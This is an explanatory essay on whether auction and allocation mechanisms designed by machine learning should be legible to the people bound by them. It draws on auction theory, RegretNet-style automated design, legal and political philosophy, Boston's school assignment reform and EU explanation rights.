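# Should Mechanisms Designed by AI Be Legible to the People Bound by Them?

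## Mechanisms, automated design and what legibility means

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people report or do into an outcome, such as who gets an item and how much they pay for it. Examples include auctions, the pay formulas of ride-hailing apps, and the procedures cities use to assign children to schools. A mechanism's participants are the people and firms bound by its rules. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with finding good rules. The designer sets a goal, assumes that participants will act in their own interests, and looks for rules that still achieve the goal. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) uses a common nickname for the field, "inverse game theory".

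Designers used to derive these rules by hand. Since the early 2000s, computers have taken over a growing part of the work, and machine learning now sets some of the prices in online advertising auctions. Whether designers owe participants rules they can understand has therefore become a practical question. Some people think they do. Others think that good enough results excuse an opaque rule, that independent checking is enough, or that governments should ban exploitative rules rather than require explanations. All of these positions depend on what "understanding a mechanism" means, and a very small auction shows that it can mean several things.

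### The second-price auction

A seller offers one item to two bidders. The first values the item at 10, meaning that it would pay at most 10, and the second values it at 4. Each hands in a sealed bid. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so if both bid what the item is worth to them, the first bidder wins and pays 4.

Neither bidder can do better by lying. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (Marla, Xu and Zhou, 2026) explains that changing a bid can change who gets the item, but the winner's price never depends on the winner's own bid. If the first bidder raises its bid to 15 or lowers it to 5, nothing changes. If it drops to 3, it loses an item it values at 10 and could have had for 4. The second bidder could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for an item it values at 4. The same reasoning holds whatever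 the rival bids, so the auction is strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting what they want, whatever the others do.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If a bidder values the item at 10 and the highest competing bid is 4, an honest bid of 10 wins but leaves the bidder with no gain, while a bid just above 4 would have gained it almost 6. Economists use "regret" to mean the most a participant could have gained by misreporting. In a strategy-proof mechanism, regret is zero.

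Welfare is the total value the outcome creates for everyone. Here it is 10, because the item goes to the bidder who values it at 10 (assume the seller has no use for it). Revenue is the part the seller collects, here 4, and the winner keeps the other 6. A second-price auction maximises welfare, since the item always goes to whoever values it most. It does not maximise revenue, which a seller can raise by setting a suitable reserve price.

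A reserve price is the lowest price at which the seller will sell. With a reserve, the winner pays the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is larger. In the example, a reserve of 8 leaves welfare at 10 but doubles revenue to 8, and the winner keeps only 2. A reserve of 11 would have prevented the sale and brought both welfare and revenue to zero. The seller has to set the reserve without knowing the bidders' values, so it risks losing the sale, but a well-chosen reserve can raise revenue on average. *Optimal Auctions Through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the textbook case of two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller expects revenue of 1/3 without a reserve and 5/12 with a reserve of 1/2.

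It's worth doing the arithmetic for the other side of that trade. Expected revenue with a reserve of $r$ comes to

$$\frac{1}{3} + r^2 - \frac{4}{3}r^3,$$

which peaks at $r = 1/2$. But a quarter of the time both bidders fall short of 1/2 and the item goes unsold, so expected welfare drops from 2/3 to 7/12. The seller gains 1/12 and the bidders together lose 1/6, which is half of everything they previously expected to keep. When auction theorists write "optimal auction" they usually mean optimal for revenue, and in this case the revenue-optimal rule is worse for the two sides taken together.

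### A secret reserve, and bids that come back

Now suppose the seller estimates a reserve of 8 from past bids and keeps it secret. The bids are 10 and 4. The winner learns that it won and that the price is 8, the same as it would have learned if the rival had bid 8.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call this kind of cover an "innocent explanation". In their example, a bidder offers $100, wins, and pays $99, and somebody else could always have bid $99. They study cheating, but a secret reserve need not involve any. A seller who fixed the reserve at 8 before opening the bids followed a rule, and honest bidding was still the best policy in that auction. But if the seller opens the bids, sees the 10, and then declares a reserve of 9.90, the auction has in effect become a first-price auction, in which honest bidding is a mistake. The winner cannot tell which of these the seller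 did. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 trade newsletter on online advertising sellers who raised price floors after the bids had arrived, and a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot. These anecdotes show that the practice exists but are little evidence of how common it is.

Learning reserves from past bids, by contrast, is common. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, already described it as widely used. Well-chosen reserves also raise revenue. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, ran a large field experiment on search advertising and found that revenue rose substantially after theory-guided reserves were introduced. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports another field experiment, in which a major publisher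 earned 35% more revenue than it did with no reserve.

The learned reserve price can still be wrong, even for the seller's own purposes. Bidders who value the item below the old reserve don't bid, so the seller never sees their values. Marla and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of this kind may not reveal which reserve earns the most. In their tests on eBay bids, a seller who reused the old opening price lost up to 54% of the best achievable revenue.

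A different problem appears when the same bidders return. Suppose the seller runs the auction weekly, starts with no reserve, and then sets each week's reserve at 80% of the previous week's highest bid. The values stay at 10 and 4. If the higher-value bidder honestly bids 10 in the first week, it pays 4 that week and the new reserve of 8 the next, keeping 6 + 2 = 8 in total. If it instead bids 5 in the first week, it still wins and pays 4, but the next reserve is only 4, so it keeps 6 + 6 = 12. Each week's auction is strategy-proof on its own, but the bidder gains 4 over the two weeks by underbidding in the first.

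*Thresholding at the monopoly price* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) examines how much a bidder can gain by bidding strategically to lower its reserve price. It describes second-price auctions with reserves as truthful only for "myopic" bidders, who ignore future rounds. In a textbook setting with two bidders, the paper's bidding method raises a buyer's utility by 57%. If every bidder adopts it, they get the same utility as in an auction with no reserve, so the seller loses its informational advantage. Few participants would work out without help that they may sometimes want to bid *above* their value, and take a loss on that sale, because doing so changes the overall pattern of their bids in a way that lowers their reserve.

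Sellers can partly offset the incentive to shade bids. According to Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, Ostrovsky and Schwarz left the highest bid in each auction out of their estimates for this reason. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh propose a rule that keeps the reserve fixed until a bid crosses a preset threshold, then raises it permanently. They show that with enough competition, honest bidding stays close to optimal under this rule. In their numerical examples, it raises revenue by up to 23% over a fixed reserve. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, a constant reserve is best when the seller already knows the distribution of values.

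### From tables of outcomes to neural networks

A reserve is one number inside a rule that a person wrote. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, proposed having a computer design the whole rule. This approach, called automated mechanism design, uses a computer to search for the rules that score best on a chosen objective. In their version, a mechanism is a table that gives an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, for each combination of reports that participants might make. The designer supplies the possible preferences, how likely each one is, and an objective such as welfare. The computer then fills in the table to maximise the objective, subject to the constraint that no participant, whatever their true preferences, can do better by lying than by reporting honestly.

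The difficulty of finding the best table depends on whether it may contain lotteries. If every entry must be a definite outcome, Conitzer and Sandholm proved the problem NP-complete even with two participants, which means that no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. If lotteries are allowed, the unknowns are probabilities, the objective and constraints are linear in them, and standard linear programming finds the best table quickly for a fixed number of participants. Lotteries can also improve the result. In one of their small examples, the best table without lotteries gives expected welfare of 5, and replacing one entry with a coin flip raises it to 5.5. The outcome with the highest total value in that row would give one participant a reason to lie. Mixing it equally with a second outcome removes that reason, but a participant who saw only that row would probably not know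 why it included a coin flip.

Tables also grow very fast. Two bidders, three items and five possible values for each item already produce 5⁶ = 15,625 rows. In the original, longer version of *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) ran this case as a linear program with about 100,000 unknowns and 4 million constraints, which took 69 hours. A later line of research avoided the table by fixing a manageable family of strategy-proof rules in advance and learning its best member from sample data. Dütting and colleagues instead used a neural network as the rule.

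### How RegretNet works

RegretNet, a system for auctions with several bidders and items, consists of two networks that each take in every bidder's bid on every item.

The allocation network outputs, for each item, the probability that each bidder gets it. A softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, including the probability that the item goes unsold, so no item can be sold twice. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder. Each bidder pays that fraction of the value it reported for what it stands to receive, so an honest bidder never pays more than the goods are worth to it. In the running example, where the bids are 10 and 4 and the first bidder gets the item, a fraction of 0.4 gives the ordinary second-price payment of 4, and a fraction of 0.8 gives the secret reserve of 8.

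These two guarantees hold by construction. Strategy-proofness doesn't, and the training process has to push the networks towards it. The researchers draw 640,000 sets of bidder values from an assumed distribution. For each set, the training program holds the networks fixed, takes one bidder at a time, and nudges that bidder's bid in whatever direction most increases the bidder's utility (the true value of what it receives, minus the payment). It takes 25 such steps per update. The gain of the best lie over the honest bid is the estimate of regret. In symbols, where $u_i$ is bidder $i$'s utility, $v_i$ its true value, $v_i'$ a possible lie and $v_{-i}$ the other bidders' honest bids,

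$$\text{regret}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{v_i'} u_i(v_i;\, v_i', v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i;\, v_i, v_{-i})\right].$$

The program then adjusts the networks' weights to make the following quantity small:

$$-\text{revenue} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\text{regret}_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \text{regret}_i\Big)^2.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a penalty rate on one bidder's regret, and $\rho$ sets the weight of an extra penalty on the total. Every 100 updates, the program raises each $\lambda_i$ in proportion to the regret that remains. Early training therefore mostly raises revenue, and later training mostly reduces the gain from lying. Suppose the payment fraction is 0.8 whatever the first bidder bids. An honest bid of 10 costs 8. The search tries a bid of 5, which still wins and costs only 4, so it records a regret of at least 4. The penalty then pushes the weights towards payments that don't depend on the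 bidder's own bid, the property that makes the second-price auction strategy-proof.

RegretNet performed well in tests on simulated bidders who reported honestly and whose values followed a distribution that the researchers chose. For one bidder and two items, where theorists know that the best achievable revenue is 0.550, it reached 0.554 with regret below 0.001. It could exceed the optimum because it isn't quite strategy-proof, as Dütting and colleagues acknowledge. For three bidders and ten items, where nobody knows the optimum, it earned 5.541, compared with 5.310 from running the best single-item auction separately for each item. It took about nine hours to solve the case that took the linear program 69.

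The finished rule is hard to read. The version for three bidders and ten items has five hidden layers of 100 nodes each. If both networks have that shape, the rule consists of roughly 90,000 numbers, none of which is "the reserve price" or "the discount for buying two". Someone can enter bids and see the results. With one bidder and two items, the researchers could also draw the whole allocation rule as a pair of coloured squares, but with three bidders and ten items the input has 30 dimensions and no comparable drawing is possible.

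Even the claim that bidders do best by being honest depends on a search for profitable lies, which could have missed some. Curry, Fan and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey *Automated Mechanism Design* that a tiny share of bidders may be able to gain a lot by lying without this showing up in the measured average. They add that a small amount of regret, meaning what a bidder could gain by lying, can cause a larger shift in how people bid.

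Some later designs are easier to read. Dütting and colleagues also built RochetNet, which handles a single bidder and learns a menu: a list of packages with prices, from which the bidder gets whichever it likes best. That makes it exactly strategy-proof, and the menu can turn out to be short. In one case they studied, it comes to three lines:

- nothing, for nothing
- the second item for certain plus a one-in-three chance of the first, for 4/3
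- both items, for 2

Extending this to several bidders proved difficult. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson, 2022) achieved exact strategy-proofness with many bidders, but the family of rules it uses doesn't always include the best one. GemNet, which the 2025 survey treats as the state of the art, gives each bidder a menu that depends on the rivals' bids, then adjusts the prices so that the bidders' separate choices never oversell an item. According to the survey, GemNet is more interpretable than RegretNet, but understanding learned mechanisms "remains challenging". GemNet's neural network generates a new menu for each set of rival bids, so a bidder could read only the menu for one occasion.

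### Three degrees of AI design

"Designed by AI" covers at least three different arrangements, and they raise different problems for a participant.

The mildest form is tuning, in which people write the rule and a learning system sets one or more numbers in it, as with the reserve of 8. *Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions* (2023) reports that Yahoo began using learned price floors (another name for reserves) for display advertising in North America in June 2021, and later extended them to other markets and to video. The estimated gain was 1.3% of annual revenue on display and 2.5% on video. Yahoo's own exchange served 13.86% fewer ads but earned 16.57% more per ad, so its revenue barely changed (+0.41%). The larger percentage gain came from ads that Yahoo then sold through Google's exchange. An advertiser could know this auction's rule in full and still not know how the floor was set.

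Learning the whole rule, as RegretNet does, goes much further, because it may leave no human-written rule to state. So far this seems to have been mostly research. The March 2025 survey reports no known case of anyone using very general automated design to field a mechanism as important as Yahoo's ad auctions.

In the third arrangement, a language model writes the rule as a computer program, as in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) and *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025). A person can read the program, but a participant may not understand it.

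### Four senses of "legible"

A mechanism can be open to a participant's understanding in four ways:

- It is *disclosed* if the participant has access to the rule, or to the facts about it that matter to them.
- It is *comprehensible* if the participant can work out from the rule roughly what will happen in a given case.
- It is *strategically clear* if the participant can see which action serves them best.
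- It is *checkable* if the participant, or someone acting for them, can confirm that the outcome followed the stated rule.

Mechanisms meet one of these criteria without meeting another more often than one might expect. Here is how variants of the example score for a bidder who sees only its own bid and its own price.

| Rule | Disclosed | Comprehensible | Strategically clear | Checkable by the winner |
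| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-price, no reserve | Yes | Yes | In theory | No |
| Second-price, announced reserve of 8 | Yes | Yes | In theory | No |
| Second-price, secret reserve of 8, one sale | In part | No | In theory | No |
| Second-price, secret reserve learned from the same bidders, many sales | In part | No | No | No |
| First-price | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| RegretNet with its weights published | Yes | No | No | No |

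In a single sale with a secret reserve, the bidder doesn't know the reserve and can't predict the price, but its best action is still simply to bid 10. So a rule can be strategically clear without full disclosure, provided that the bidder has reason to believe the seller set the reserve in advance. Publishing RegretNet's weights, by contrast, discloses everything but leaves the bidder no better able to predict a price.

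The "in theory" entries are there because a rule can be mathematically strategy-proof without being strategically clear, which depends on what people notice. Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, had laboratory subjects bid against one rival in an honest second-price auction. Everyone first had to pass a quiz on the instructions, so they presumably understood the rule. Only 18% of the 460 bids equalled the bidder's true value, and 28% came within one token of it on a scale of 0 to 100. Another 39% were too high, which in this auction can only hurt the bidder. The errors roughly cancelled out (bids averaged about 1.01 times value), so a seller looking at averages would not have noticed them.

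Checkability has the opposite pattern. The first-price auction is the only rule in the table that a winner can check alone, because the winner should pay exactly what it bid. But bidders have to guess what others will bid to decide their own bids. Akbarpour and Li prove that this tension is general. A revenue-optimal auction in which only the winner pays can have any two of three properties, but not all three: bidders submit a single sealed bid, honest bidding is always best, and the seller has no profitable way to cheat undetected. The ascending auction, where the price climbs until one bidder remains, has the last two but needs many rounds of communication, and Akbarpour and Li point out that some internet advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds.

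When people can't check that a mechanism follows its rules, their best strategy can also become less clear. In another arm of Dianat and Freer's experiment, a human seller saw the bids and could charge the winner any price up to the winning bid. Many sellers overcharged, though usually by less than they could have. Bidders responded by bidding about 83% of what the item was worth to them.

Announcing the reserve gives bidders only limited help in checking the price. If the seller announces 8 and charges 8, the price matches the announcement, but if the seller charges 9, the winner can't rule out that a rival bid 9. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) argues that even a first-price auction with public announcements can leave room for a secret side deal between the seller and one bidder. An auditor with all the bids and a time-stamped record of the reserve could settle the matter,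 confirming the price of 8 in a moment. The auditor could rerun RegretNet just as easily, since a trained network computes its allocation and payments in a few milliseconds, and could certify that the outcome followed the rule without understanding the reasons for the rule.

Showing everyone all the bids would also work, but losing bidders often have good reasons to keep their values private, for instance because they will negotiate with the same seller next month. However, *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) shows that if a second-price auction hides from the seller how far the losing values lie below the price, the seller can manipulate the winner's payment without any bidder being able to detect it.

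## The view that people are owed rules they can understand

The idea that people should be able to understand the rules that bind them is much older than automated design, and its best-known defences concern law and the state. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller tells of a King Rex who fails in eight ways to give his subjects laws. Three of the failures resemble problems from the auction example. Rex writes a code and promises to decide every case by it, but keeps it secret, much as a seller might hide a reserve price. When he does publish a code, neither citizens nor trained lawyers can understand it, and a bidder given RegretNet's weights is in roughly the same position. When he later has a clear public code, his judgments bear no relation to it, like those of a seller who announces a second-price auction and then picks the reserve after opening the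 bids.

Fuller turned these failures into requirements. Lawmakers must make their laws public, write them clearly, and see that officials apply them as announced. Laws must also be general, consistent, possible to obey, reasonably stable and not retroactive. Fuller thought that total failure on any one of these leaves a society with no legal system at all, rather than a bad one. He reasoned that law rests on a kind of bargain, in which a government expects people to follow the declared rules and in return assures them that it will judge them by those rules. If people can't find out what the rules are, or if officials ignore the rules, people get nothing in return for obeying.

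Promulgation matches one sense of "legible", that rules are disclosed, and clarity matches another, that they are comprehensible. Applying rules as announced is not quite the same as being checkable, since an honest official can apply them faithfully with nobody watching. But Fuller pointed out that unless the rules are published, nobody can catch officials who fail to follow them.

John Rawls's publicity condition, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is mainly about the principles behind the rules. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. They must choose knowing that everyone will know the principles, and will know that everyone else knows them. This excludes any principle that works only while people are unaware of it. The same test can apply to auction rules. Setting a reserve price from last week's highest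 bid fails the test, because it works as the seller hopes only while bidders don't know about it. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's threshold rule comes closer to passing, since it doesn't rely on the bidders' ignorance.

Neither Fuller nor Rawls made strategic clarity a separate requirement, probably because people who know a law usually know how to act under it, as a motorist who knows the speed limit does. But a first-price auction could meet all eight of Fuller's requirements and still leave bidders unsure what to bid.

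### Why people need explanations

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a scoring model meant to identify poor teachers, and fired people partly on the basis of its scores. Teachers could find nobody to explain the firings. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to introduce an argument that runs as follows:

1. A right limits what decision-makers may do. People have such a right if the limit protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and comes at a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.
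2. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, planning around them, and getting mistakes put right.
3. This interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, whether public or private.
4. Opaque rules threaten it.
5. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
6. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

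Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to defend one of the more easily doubted claims, that people need explanations and not just evidence that something went wrong. Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and they would have learned very little from the word "red". To contest the decision, they would need to know why the employer thought the test mattered.

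The case could just as easily show that people need lawyers. Vredenburgh partly accepts this, and adds that institutions should provide free experts and advocates, as welfare offices once did with caseworkers. With that addition the argument is more plausible, but it no longer requires participants to understand much themselves.

Vredenburgh argues that a general description of the rule is often enough, which limits the burden of explaining it. Australia's "Robodebt" system looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first six months and then claimed benefits for the other six, the system would treat them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights with no income, and could demand money back. Anyone who learned about the averaging could spot the error without seeing the code or their own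 file.

Robodebt's rule was simple, unlike a neural network's. For complex systems, Vredenburgh suggests explaining decisions with a simpler model that closely imitates the complex one, which still makes the decisions. This seems weakest where a small inaccuracy costs money. An approximation of RegretNet that predicted most prices well could still mislead a bidder about the one sale that mattered. Vredenburgh acknowledges that simplified explanations can create an illusion of understanding, and makes the response depend on the stakes. If the stakes are low, there is no right to an explanation. If they are high and the institution distributes harms or entitlements, its procedure must give people some chance to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation can be enough.

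Of the arguments here from political and legal philosophy, this one comes closest to requiring strategic clarity. To plan, people need to know what they could do to get the result they want. To correct mistakes, they need a disclosed rule and some way to check how it was applied. They don't need to know how the software works internally to do either.

### What the powerful owe the public

Lazar (2022) reaches a conclusion similar to Vredenburgh's in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*. Lazar starts from what makes it acceptable for anyone to hold power over others, rather than from what the person facing a decision needs.

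Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. It is in tension with their freedom, their standing as equals, and the community's ability to govern itself. Good results don't remove that tension. The powerful must also act within proper limits and procedures, and must have the right to decide. Where power is used to govern and the stakes are high, Lazar argues, both conditions depend on publicity, meaning that the people who authorise the power must be able to tell whether its holders meet them. They can tell only if the powerful can explain their decisions.

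Lazar imagines a town that agrees to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. The stranger is a constable but cannot prove it, and Lazar thinks the order gives you no reason to obey. The secrecy seems to remove the constable's authority, not just make it harder to verify.

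A critic can accept the example and still reject the general claim. A judge who decides every case correctly behind closed doors may well be acting legitimately, even though nobody outside can know it. Lazar replies that part of being treated as an equal is being able to tell that you are. This is persuasive about citizens and their government, but less obviously true of customers and a shop.

The duty Lazar describes is also limited. The powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only have to be able to give them when asked. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to follow the explanations, but they needn't cover a model's technical workings. If an explanation would help people game the system, the powerful can give it to elected representatives in private. So the argument supports disclosure and checkability, but someone other than the participant may receive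 the explanation and do the checking. A seller could meet this duty without telling bidders anything about how it sets the reserve.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on Lazar but sets a further requirement. It ties legitimacy to whether the people subject to power can recognise it as rightful, so it calls for the governing framework to be explained in terms that ordinary audiences understand. The risk is that people might also recognise a bad rule as rightful if they are given a soothing account of it. Lazar's requirement is harder to fake, because citizens must be able to find out whether the power really is legitimate.

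### An auction one can leave

Many private auctions, unlike states, are easy to leave. Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions and warned that they might not suit private associations. Fuller, by contrast, counted the internal rules of clubs, churches, schools and trade associations as law. Vredenburgh and Lazar give much weight to whether people have alternatives. Vredenburgh applies her view to private institutions that unavoidably exercise coercive or manipulative power, or distribute goods that matter for justice. Lazar holds that accepting a company's terms counts for little unless people could reasonably have refused them.

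Someone bidding once for a painting can choose not to take part, so under either argument that bidder is owed little beyond the protection against fraud that the law already provides. A family that needs a school place, or a driver who relies on one app to pay the rent, has a far stronger claim to understandable rules. Online advertisers fall in between. Many employ specialists and can move their spending to another exchange, though a small business may find that only one or two exchanges reach its customers.

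The freedom to leave also protects bidders less than it seems to when the rule is opaque, because it helps them only if they can tell that they are doing badly. A bidder who can't see how much a learned reserve costs them has no particular reason to look elsewhere. Lazar adds that one person's consent can harm people who never agreed, for instance when shared data lets a company draw conclusions about others. This applies directly to learned reserves, because one bidder's honest bids help set the price another bidder faces.

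### Boston's school places

Boston's school assignment system is the best-documented case of a public body changing a mechanism for reasons like these. People wrote both the old rule and the new one without machine learning. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) is an account of the change by the economists who advised the city.

Families ranked up to five schools. Under the old procedure, each school first filled its seats from the children who had ranked it first. Siblings of current pupils and children living nearby had priority, and a lottery broke ties. Any remaining seats went to unassigned children who had ranked the school second, then third, and so on. Each assignment was final as soon as it was made.

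Suppose a family likes school A best, then B, then C, and A and B are both popular. The family ranks them honestly, and the child fails to get into A. By then B is full of children who ranked it first, some of whom may live farther away and have lower priority there. C may also fill up before the procedure reaches third choices. If the family had ranked B first, the child might have got into B.

None of this was secret. The school district's own guide suggested that parents consider less popular schools to improve their chances of getting their "first choice" (the guide's quotation marks). A parents' group in the west of the city advised members to pair a popular first choice with a "safe" second one. When the economists first met school officials, the officials doubted that parents ranked strategically. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the officials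 named the Lyndon. Asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because you can't get in without priority.

The economists could not see families' true preferences, so they looked for a choice that would be a mistake whatever a family wanted. If more children rank a school first than it has places, ranking it second is useless and may lose the child a place at a school further down the list. Many local parents seem to have understood this about the Lyndon, which had 50 places and which 151 families ranked first but only 45 ranked second. The Timilty, a middle school open to the whole city, had 263 places, and 618 families ranked it first. Another 536 ranked it second, and none of them could get a place that way. The economists suggest that parents applying to citywide schools lacked the help that neighbourhood groups gave.

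In the 2001–02 data, 2,910 of 15,135 children (19%) had two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 782 of these ended up with no assignment. Deleting the second choice would have got 63 of those 782 a place at a school they had listed. The harm that the economists could prove was therefore small, at 0.4% of all the children, but this is a lower bound because it counts only one kind of mistake and one way of fixing it. The official success rates did not reveal the problem either. They showed that between 77% and 86% of children got their stated first choice, but many families had chosen what to state with the odds in mind.

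In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to adopt a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each child applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected children apply to their next choice, which compares them with the applicants it is already holding and may drop one of those. Seats become final only when the rejections stop. Applying to a first choice therefore doesn't hurt a child's chances at their second if the first rejects them, and no family can gain by misreporting its preferences. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended the change as a way to level the playing field between parents who strategised well and parents who didn't.

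Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues believe this was the first time a public body adopted strategy-proofness for the sake of transparency, fairness and equal access. The argument is about who gets the seats and doesn't show that the new rule makes families better off in total. Featherstone and Niederle, in *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms*, find that strategy-proof rules can reduce efficiency when families don't know one another's preferences.

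Boston's old rule was legible in one sense, since the city had disclosed it and its steps are arguably easier to follow than those of deferred acceptance. But families lacked strategic clarity, which Boston supplied by replacing the rule instead of explaining it better. By the same reasoning, an unreadable learned mechanism would be acceptable if its regret were exactly zero and someone trustworthy could prove it, because participants could then safely follow the advice to be honest. RegretNet doesn't meet that standard, but RochetNet does for a single bidder.

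### What a strategy-proof rule can still hide

Hitzig (2019) is more critical of the same reform, which is the case study in *The normative gap*. Boston's assignment rules have a long history of conflict over race and busing. Hitzig argues that mechanism design can implement an elaborate theory of what justice would look like under ideal conditions, which creates a gap between the policymakers' goals and the objectives in the economists' design. The people affected may also lose ways to criticise the policy on moral grounds, because a political question now looks technical.

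Boston's priority for children living near a school shows how this can happen. As a compromise, the city gave children from each school's surrounding "walk zone" priority for half of its seats. Dur, Kominers, Pathak and Sönmez later showed in *Reserve Design* (2018) that the compromise had almost no effect because of the order in which the computer filled the seats.

A small example shows why. A school has two walk-zone seats and two open seats, and the lottery ranks neighbours and outsiders alternately, starting with a neighbour. If the school fills the walk-zone seats first, they go to the two neighbours with the best lottery numbers, and the open seats go to the top two outsiders. The school admits two neighbours and two outsiders, just as it would with no walk-zone priority. If it fills the open seats first, they go to one neighbour and one outsider, the next two neighbours get the walk-zone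 seats, and the school admits three neighbours. Boston filled the walk-zone seats first. The city dropped the priority in 2013, after the economists had pointed out how little it did.

Parents had full strategic clarity throughout, and ranking schools honestly was their best strategy. But when they argued about walk zones at public meetings, they could not have known that the compromise at issue barely existed in practice. Strategic clarity helps people act within a rule, but to judge the rule they need to know its objective and its actual effects, which is closer to what Rawls and Lazar have in mind.

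Automated design has an advantage here because the designer has to write down the objective, which is usually the most readable part of the system. RegretNet's objective is to maximise revenue, with a penalty when bidders can gain by lying, and anyone can understand that well enough to object to it. Publishing the objective is easy, but it would not have been enough in Boston, where the stated policy was clear and the outcome differed from it. A designer who takes Hitzig's point seriously would therefore publish measured effects as well.

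### The European right to an explanation

The European Union has partly made this view law. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says that when an automated process makes a decision about someone, that person should have access to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) notes that there was a dispute for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

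The EU's Court of Justice answered much of that question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

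This is close to Vredenburgh's standard. The information must be comprehensible, so raw disclosure, such as publishing a network's weights, would not be enough. But the right covers only decisions that rest on personal data, involve no meaningful human judgment, and have legal or similarly significant effects. It doesn't cover a company bidding for advertising space, and it probably wouldn't cover a person bidding once for a painting.

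The court's suggestion would also cause problems in some mechanisms. It is useful and mostly harmless to tell a loan applicant that a lower debt would have changed the answer. But if a repeat bidder is told that a lower bid this week would have meant a lower reserve next week, that explanation is just as accurate and shows the bidder how to game the auction. Where a mechanism is not strategy-proof, a good explanation may change how people behave and so change the outcome it was meant to explain.

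The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and Uber drivers. It covers automated systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, and it expressly includes systems that set the price of individual jobs. Platforms must tell workers the main parameters these systems use and how much each counts. They must explain decisions on request, and give written reasons if they suspend an account or refuse to pay for work. Workers can ask for a human review and should have an answer within two weeks. Their representatives get fuller information and may bring in an expert, whom larger platforms must pay for. This is very close to Vredenburgh's proposal for free experts.

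Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments rather than companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, a driver generally cannot invoke it directly against a private platform.

### If few people read the explanation

One objection is that companies would be spending money on documents that almost nobody would use. Most people don't read terms and conditions, many don't want to, and experiments suggest that those who do often misunderstand them.

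Fuller had already answered a version of this objection. He thought it foolish to expect citizens to read all the laws. But he argued that if even one person in a hundred looks up the rules of their trade, that person has a right to find them, and nobody can say in advance who it will be. Other people also copy those who know the rules. Publication also allows critics to attack bad laws and makes it harder for officials to ignore good ones. Lazar's version requires only that an explanation be available if someone asks for it, so it depends on even fewer readers. Vredenburgh thinks it would be wrong to expect everyone to study every institution they deal with, because people have other things to do with their lives.

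These replies work well when the few people who read the rules help everyone else. Once somebody had identified the averaging error in Robodebt, the discovery was useful to everyone with a false debt notice. In Boston's old school system, by contrast, a few well-informed parents studied the rule and used what they learned to get their children places that other children then could not have, which made the competition less equal.

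The reply that a right can matter even when few people use it is strong for errors, abuses and unlawful rules, where one complaint can fix the problem for everyone. It is much weaker where participants compete for a fixed number of places and knowing the rule is an advantage. In those cases, the level-playing-field argument favours a rule under which honesty is the best strategy, so that families who never read the guide are not disadvantaged.

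## The view that better outcomes can justify an opaque rule

A family in Boston can now rank schools honestly, and do as well as the rule allows, without learning how deferred acceptance works. Some people argue from cases like this that participants mostly want a good school, decent pay or a low price, and that understanding the rule matters to them because it helps them get those things. On this view, if an unreadable rule reliably gets them more, insisting on a readable one leaves them with less of what they wanted.

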